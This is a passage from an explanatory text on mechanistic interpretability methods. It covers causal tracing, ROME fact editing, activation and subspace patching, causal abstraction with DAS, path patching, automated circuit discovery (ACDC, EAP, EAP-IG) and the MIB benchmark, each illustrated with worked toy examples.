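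For each model, task and type of aphasia, the search removed each head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic the answer became. It then removed heads cumulatively in this order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%. Finally, it restored every head that didn't need to be removed to stay above that threshold. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models, and the resulting lesions contained between 1 and 578 heads.

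In the 50 lesions with more than one head, no head was enough by itself. The researchers point out that this follows mostly from the method, so it isn't strong evidence for distributed computation. If a single head had been enough, the search would normally have stopped there, as it did four times. The method also explains why nearly every head in a lesion was necessary, since the search had already put back the heads that weren't.

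The models' tolerance of single removals depends less on the method. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads did not change a word of the Cinderella story. Removing a chosen set of 101 heads together reduced the story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although the model still answered that it knew the story.

The researchers also restored heads to their normal outputs while the model read the prompt, but left them removed while it wrote. Restoring all of a lesion's heads ended the aphasia-like answer in 53 of the 54 cases. Restoring just one head often ended it too, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13% resembled healthy speech. A smaller lesion was therefore often no milder, which is not what we would expect if the heads' separate effects simply added up. A single head made such a difference partly because, in most cases, the search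 stopped only when putting back any further head would have lowered the target's probability to 50% or below.

The results don't show that these heads form a circuit for a particular kind of speech. On new prompts, the damaged models did worse at understanding and repeating language, but lesions meant to cause Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The two kinds of lesion also overlapped, with a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads appearing in the larger one.

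## Swapping activations to locate a fact or a variable

To find out what information a component carries, researchers swap its activations between runs. Removing the component shows only what the model loses without it. If the answer changes to match the information from the other run, the component may carry that information, but a swap can also change the answer through a route that the model never uses on its own.

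### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
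3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position. The rest of the network continues from there.

The effect of the restored activation is:

effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − its probability in the corrupted run

Suppose the probability is 92% in the clean run, 0% in the corrupted run and 40% after the researcher restores one activation. That activation has an effect of 40 percentage points, even though all the other activations still come from the corrupted prompt.

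Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model answers.

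To test this, they edited the weights of a single MLP with a method they call ROME. It treats the matrix W, through which the MLP writes to the residual stream, as a lookup table. The MLP's neuron activations at "Space Needle" form a key k, and W turns the key into a value. ROME adds the smallest kind of correction that gives this key a new value v, one that makes the model answer "Paris":

W′ = W + a bᵀ, with a and b chosen so that W′k = v

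The choice of b also keeps the change small for other keys. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took the success of such edits as support for their account of where facts are stored.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

If that reasoning were right, an edit would work best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet edits in that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone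 accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact. It never accounted for more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

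The running sum in the residual stream helps explain this. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", and no other layer contributes. Tracing correctly points to layer 6. Now a researcher edits layer 9 so that it adds 10 to the score of "Paris" for the same subject. The model answers "Paris", although layer 6 still adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". Tracing locates information during an ordinary run, but a successful edit shows only that a change in that layer can override the information, which is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

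Recent evidence on whether tracing helps with editing is limited. Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which edits guided by tracing rivalled fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). This shows that tracing can lead to a good edit, as it did for ROME. To show that the tracing itself helped, researchers would have to find that the same edit does worse in places that tracing did not identify. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which suggests that some facts have no single location for tracing to find. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for today's largest models.

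### Swapping along one direction

An activation usually carries many kinds of information, and swapping all of it changes them all at once. Researchers who want to move only one feature can swap just the part of the activation that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, then:

patched activation = base + (v · source − v · base) v

The base is the activation in the run the researcher wants to change, and the source is the activation from the other run. The swap replaces the base's value along v with the source's and leaves the rest of the base unchanged.

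Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction v can mislead. In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the feature, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 for every text. The base is (1, 0), the source is (−1, 0), and v is (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The source's value along v is about −0.71 and the base's is about 0.71, a difference of about −1.41. Patching adds this difference times v, which is (−1, −1), to the base, so the patched activation is (0, −1).

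| Part swapped in from the source | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal swap changes the output, and in the other direction, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), it changes the output to +1. It does this by moving the difference in the first coordinate into the second, which never varies in ordinary runs. A researcher who tried only this swap would wrongly conclude that the layer passes the feature on to the output. The last two rows show that swapping the whole activation leaves the output unchanged.

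MLPs in real models have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". The feature was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They used gradients to find the direction whose swap best changed the model's answer, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced, on average, the right name's lead over the repeated name (the logit difference), as a percentage of the original lead. A value above 100% means the repeated name came out ahead on average.

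| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all neuron activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: best direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: best direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: best direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: best direction, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

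The MLP behaves like the two-coordinate example. Swapping activations along one direction removes nearly half of the lead, but swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part of the direction that can't affect the output is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the known circuit.

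The MLP result could also mean that two parts of the MLP both carry the feature in ordinary runs and cancel each other out, and that the swap disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would have to happen in almost every MLP that sits between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights cannot have learned anything about names.

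Their work also suggests that fact edits succeed in so many layers because an edit can work by activating an unused pathway through a layer that never stored the fact. They show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the edit's score fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success.

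### Are these illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network actually represents information. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will often include a part that can't affect the output.

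Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the real carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusion. Copying the value of either one from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the part of the third number's direction that can't affect the output. Swapping along what remains gives an output of only 1.8, so the real carrier seems to fail the test.

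This result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Stretching it back to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, makes the output 5 again, although Wu and colleagues write that this step would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden numbers reverses the roles of the two directions.

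The results from GPT-2 matter more. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, given that the model solves over 90% of these prompts. They also point out that the right name can lose a large share of a tiny lead without any change in behaviour. For example, if its probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, it loses about half of its lead. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the lead is important, and three like it would change the answer.

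Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against these directions, because Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each one on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only copy over the other answer. This objection does not apply to the directions for name position, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences.

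For someone trying to locate a feature, I find the swap of all the MLP's activations the most informative result.

It had no effect in the intended direction, so this MLP does not pass on the name's position in an ordinary run, unless two parts cancel out. The direction shows what the network could do with an unusual activation.

Wu and colleagues also tested which attention heads carry the name's position. Swapping activations along one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, but swapping along any direction in a single head of that layer flipped none. Swapping the two heads that earlier work had singled out together flipped fewer than 20%, and only swapping all the layer's heads together gave the full effect. Each head may still carry part of the signal, since a contribution too small to flip an answer isn't counted, but testing one head at a time would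 have missed this variable.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Locating one variable does not explain how the model uses it. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a complete algorithm and test whether the network responds to swaps as the algorithm would. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z.

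To test whether a network adds x, y and z by first computing x + y, a researcher picks a location that might hold that sum. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

One pair of inputs is not enough to tell what the location holds. The next table shows why, listing the outputs to expect with this source input and with another if the location holds something else.

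| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The first source gives 12 whichever two numbers the network has added, while the second gives a different result for each of the five possibilities. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With digits from 0 to 9, a location that has no effect on the output would still score 6.7% by chance, because x + y is sometimes the same in both inputs.

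*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. A score below 100% can mean the algorithm is right only for some inputs or some layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this problem in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It tests five hypotheses about each layer: the numbers are still separate, the model has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three.

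Geiger and colleagues applied their method to a logic task in which a model compares two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A BERT model got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that defines the right answers, while the older network did not.

### Looking for a variable across many neurons

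A variable such as x + y need not have a neuron of its own. Suppose two neurons hold these mixtures:

first neuron = 0.6 (x + y) + 0.8 z

second neuron = 0.8 (x + y) − 0.6 z

The rest of the network computes 1.4 times the first neuron plus 0.2 times the second, which equals x + y + z. The base (1, 2, 3) gives activations of (4.2, 0.6), and the source (4, 7, 5) gives (10.6, 5.8). If the source's x + y replaces the base's, the algorithm predicts an output of 11 + 3 = 14.

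| Part swapped in from the source | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (10.6, 0.6) | 14.96 |
| Second neuron | (4.2, 5.8) | 7.04 |
| Part along (0.6, 0.8) | (9, 7) | 14 |

Swapping the activation's value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the predicted output, because that value is exactly x + y. Swapping either neuron alone does not, because each neuron's value also depends on z.

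*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions automatically. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation's coordinates, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates between many pairs of inputs, and compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions. It then uses gradients to adjust the rotation until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. In the original method, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns this number too.

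DAS can reveal structure that is invisible in single neurons. Wu and colleagues describe a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, matched or mismatched. The network follows a simple algorithm exactly, but the algorithm's variables are spread over several neurons.

### When the map does the computing

An alignment map turns an activation into the coordinates to be swapped. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no restrictions on the map, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some activation.

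In the addition example, these conditions let the map compute x + y itself, because every input leaves a distinct activation from which the map can recover x, y and z. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that the rest of the network turns into the predicted sum. The test then succeeds whether or not the network computed x + y, a risk that complex probes also carry.

The problem also arises in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve the task. A trained model needed a less complex map than an untrained one, so the maps did reveal something about training. But the researchers see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

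One remedy is to allow only linear maps, for which this proof does not hold. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, because it reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable in a non-linear form, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks did. A ban on non-linear maps would miss any such variables found later.

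Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can link two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature. Unlike in the two-coordinate example, both directions may have real uses in the model. They prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough relative to the change needed in the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

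To demonstrate this, they chose a rule that no competent model of English should follow: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a map that made swaps follow this rule. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates.

That rule is implausible, but the researchers' second case is more believable. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. The researchers looked for this carry in Llama-3.1-8B. If they replace the carry in "27 and 64" with the zero carry from "18 and 11", the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

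Three checks suggest that the model does not use what Sutter and colleagues found. First, the direction that separates sums with a carry from those without one is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer by ten. Second, the same signal could also be linked to changes other than ten, which a real carry would not produce. Third, removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts might have compensated, so this third check is not conclusive by itself. For a real rule, that verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, the two directions were not at right angles and could be lined up.

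### Several explanations for one network

Even without a spurious map, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. The first copy of x could supply the answer while the other two cancel out, or the last copy could supply it while the first two cancel out. Swapping either the first or the last copy from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, so an interchange intervention supports both explanations.

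Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often more than one explanation fits the same network. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Different sets of components reproduced a network's behaviour, and the same set allowed different interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the interchange tests for one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. High accuracy therefore does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits, even when the test covers every possible input.

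Having several competing explanations matters less if they all describe the same process. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds multiple explanations in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that the different sets of components perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the sets it studied, which could not replace one another. When the sets are not interchangeable, the choice of explanation can change what a researcher predicts the model will do.

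The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons that seem to explain answers in three families of pretrained models and tests every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with values from other texts.

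## Finding circuits by testing the connections between components

Swapping a component's output changes what every later part of the model receives, so the result doesn't show which of those parts mattered. In GPT-2 small, the MLP in layer 8 could affect the answer directly, through the final vector, or indirectly, by changing what the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 compute. Researchers can tell these routes apart by testing connections instead of components. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to one later component. Each component reads a sum from the residual stream, so a researcher can change one term of that sum for one later component without changing it for the others.

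A circuit is a set of components and the connections, called edges, through which they act. Edges greatly outnumber components. GPT-2 small, for example, has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP layers, but 32,491 edges link them to one another, to the input and to the output, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

### Path patching

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of valid two-digit years minus that of invalid ones. This probability difference averaged 81.7%, out of a possible 100%. They also made a version of each sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 will favour years above 01 when it receives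 this version, including many that are wrong for the original sentence.

Path patching tests the edge from MLP 10, the MLP in layer 10, to the output in four steps:

1. Run the model on the 1732 sentence and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the 1701 sentence and save MLP 10's output.
3. Return to the 1732 run and replace MLP 10's term in the final vector with the one from the 1701 run. Layer 11 still receives the original term.
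4. Compute the probabilities and record how far the probability difference falls.

Suppose MLP 10 directly adds 3 to the score of a valid year, and layer 11 adds another 2 because of what it receives from MLP 10. Suppose also that the 1701 sentence produces neither contribution. Replacing MLP 10's output everywhere with its output from the 1701 sentence then lowers the score by 5, while patching only the edge from MLP 10 to the model's output lowers it by 3.

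Researchers test longer routes the same way. For the route from a head through MLP 10 to the output, they change the head's term in MLP 10's input, recompute MLP 10, and pass the new result only to the final vector.

A "direct" effect can mean different things. In the original version of the technique, from *Interpretability in the Wild*, researchers held the other attention heads at their original values but let the MLPs recompute, so the direct effect of one head on another included anything that passed through the MLPs between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about which routes matter.

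### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct edge to it from each of the 156 components and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 mattered most. An MLP at the last position has no direct access to the start year, so attention heads have to move the number to that position. Patching routes through the MLPs identified seven such heads, in layers 5 to 9.

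The next table shows how much the model's performance dropped when they patched only some of an MLP's routes.

| MLP | Direct edge to the output | Routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The heads attend to the start year and raise the score of that same number. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of higher numbers, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. The logit lens shows no such pattern in MLP 8's output. Someone who judged MLP 8 by that output alone would probably leave it out of the circuit, although the later MLPs depend on it.

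The comparison also requires many neurons. A neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of scores, but the correct pattern depends on the start year, so none of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons can make the comparison alone. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the correct pattern.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 sentences into every route outside it. The probability difference fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of its original value. When they instead fed the 01 sentences into only the circuit, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

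### Automated search

Hanna and colleagues decided by hand which route to patch next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with all the edges and moves backwards from the output:

1. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the changed text.
2. Measure how much further this moves the model's output from the original, using the KL divergence.
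3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge replaced for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had already found by hand. But it has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which is slow in large models.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let e be what an edge carries in the original run, e′ what it carries in the changed run, and g the gradient of the output score with respect to e. Then:

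effect of replacing the edge ≈ (e′ − e) · g

If an edge has the value 2 in the original run and 0.5 in the changed one, and the gradient is 3, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) × 3 = −4.5. Two ordinary runs give all the values of e and e′, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The score can't be the KL divergence from the original output, because that divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so all its gradients there are zero.

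On two of three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, even though its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful ranking. Syed and colleagues also point out that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

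### When either connection is enough

The gradient is least helpful when two edges back each other up. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show this with a toy model in which two edges carry a and b:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b))

Each edge carries 1 in the intact model and 0 once it is removed. As in the earlier toy model where either part was enough, only removing both edges lowers the output from 1 to 0.

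In the intact model, a + b is 2. The output doesn't change until the sum drops below 1, so a tiny change to either number has no effect and both gradients are zero. EAP therefore gives each edge a score of (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 and would discard both, although the output depends entirely on them.

ACDC does slightly better. If it tests a first, it finds no effect and removes that edge. Removing b then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search.

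One improvement, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between the changed text and the original. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so each edge scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1. This works only because both edges change together. If b stayed at 1 while a rose, the gradient would be 0 throughout.

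*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this averaging to edges in a method called EAP-IG. It uses five points, so it takes five times as long as EAP. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour well, even though the scores were still inaccurate estimates of the exact effects. But the averaging doesn't reliably reveal backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found the known backup name movers with an AUC of 0.581, compared with 0.650 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.5 for guessing.

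Chen and colleagues instead add a test in the opposite direction, starting from the changed text and restoring one edge at a time. The next table shows the size of each edge's effect when both edges carry 1 in the original run and 0 in the changed run.

| How the edges combine | Removing one from the original run | Restoring one in the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 |
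| Their effects add up | 1 | 1 |

Using both tests finds all the edges and shows how they combine. In GPT-2 small's name-filling task, "either is enough" edges almost always came from components with the same function, such as several induction heads, while "both are needed" edges usually came from components with different functions. Removing the circuits found with both tests did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found with the usual one-way test. On their own, however, the new circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the old ones, so that measure alone gives little reason to prefer them.

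### Circuits that differ by position

EAP usually adds up an edge's scores over all token positions, so the resulting circuit includes the edge at every position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two ways this misleads. Here are made-up scores for three edges.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
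|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

Edge A has the largest effects but ranks last, because those effects cancel out across positions. Edge C ranks first, although its effect at any one position is small. Averaging over positions would give the same ranking.

In GPT-2 small's name-filling task, Haklay and colleagues found that effects can cancel out in an edge's score, and that scoring can overrate edges with small effects at many positions. To measure cancellation, they compared the top 1% of edges under scoring rules that do and don't allow it, and 17.1% of the edges differed. Only 3.9% differed when they applied the same rule to different samples of prompts. For overrating, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

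Their method scores each edge separately at every position and adds the edges that attention creates between positions. This is simple when all prompts have the same length. When lengths differ, they divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can draw up the labels, and it did better when the researchers told it which tokens most affected the studied model's output. For example, with this information it separated the last two digits of the start year, the ones that matter for the comparison, instead of putting all four digits into one span.

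On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Much of this reduction comes from dropping copies of an edge at positions where it has no effect, but those copies made the ordinary circuits imprecise. The method requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, so it can't be used on most ordinary text.

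### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers commonly use three tests to judge a circuit:

- A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is replaced.
- It is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model after the same parts are removed from both.
- It is minimal if every part makes a difference, at least once some of the others are gone.

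In the toy model where either edge is enough, a circuit with only edge a is faithful, because it outputs 1, and it is also minimal. But it isn't complete, because removing a lowers the circuit's output to 0, while the full model without a still outputs 1. Adding edge b makes the circuit complete. The circuit stays minimal because b affects the output once a is removed.

Checking every possible removal takes too long for a large circuit, so Chen and colleagues test completeness more simply, by checking whether the model fails at the task without the circuit. The greater-than circuit passes this test. The published circuit for filling in names is less complete without its backups, and adding the heads that Gong and colleagues' method ranked highest lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

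Removing a circuit can also damage performance on a task because the circuit contains parts that the model needs for everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended task. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one version of EAP-IG damaged the intended task as much as removing those chosen by the best methods, on four tasks out of five. After the subtraction, this version's score was negative on three tasks because it had often chosen the same heads for different tasks.

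### How the replacement value changes the verdict

Even faithfulness depends on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that every such experiment involves, including whether to replace whole components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and at which positions. No two of the published studies it compares make all six choices the same way. Software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), which combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostics, makes it easier to compare methods under the same conditions.

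The replacement value determines what the test measures. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every text, and a later neuron works only if it receives more than 4. Setting the component's output to zero breaks the model, which shows that the model depends on that output. Replacing it with its average, or with its value from another text, changes nothing because both values are also 5. This shows that the component carries no information that distinguishes the texts.

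The greater-than circuit has the same limitation. It explains why the model assigns higher probability to some years than to others, but not why it writes a year at all. Both versions of a sentence call for a two-digit year, so a component that only detects this does the same thing in both, and path patching can't find it.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark to determine which methods work best. Its circuit track uses four tasks: filling in names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model is tested only on tasks that suit its abilities and the way it splits numbers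 into tokens.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of full model − score with everything replaced)

The score is a logit difference, which measures the right answer's lead. If it is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out a component that lowers the score by 2, its score could be 6 and its faithfulness 1.5.

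They measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that do better than the model. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises any departure from the model's behaviour. The table gives CMD, where lower is better, for some of the methods. A dash means the method took too much time or memory.

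| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

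EAP-IG did best overall, though plain EAP was often close. Circuits made of whole components did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing edges. Exact patching, which should be the most accurate, did badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of replacing one edge at a time poorly predicts the effect of replacing many together. The learned mask, which considers many edges at once, was not the best method either.

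The benchmark also shows how much the replacement value matters. On GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used values from another text and 0.29 when it used averages. But the final evaluation also uses values from another text, which favours a search that does the same. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, averages did slightly better at finding the right edges, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73 for values from another text.

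A second track compares methods for locating variables, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The directions trained by DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in an activation.

### Better scores, and what they reward

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. By September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one importance score per component or edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps about that many of the top-ranked parts, mostly replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer's lead.

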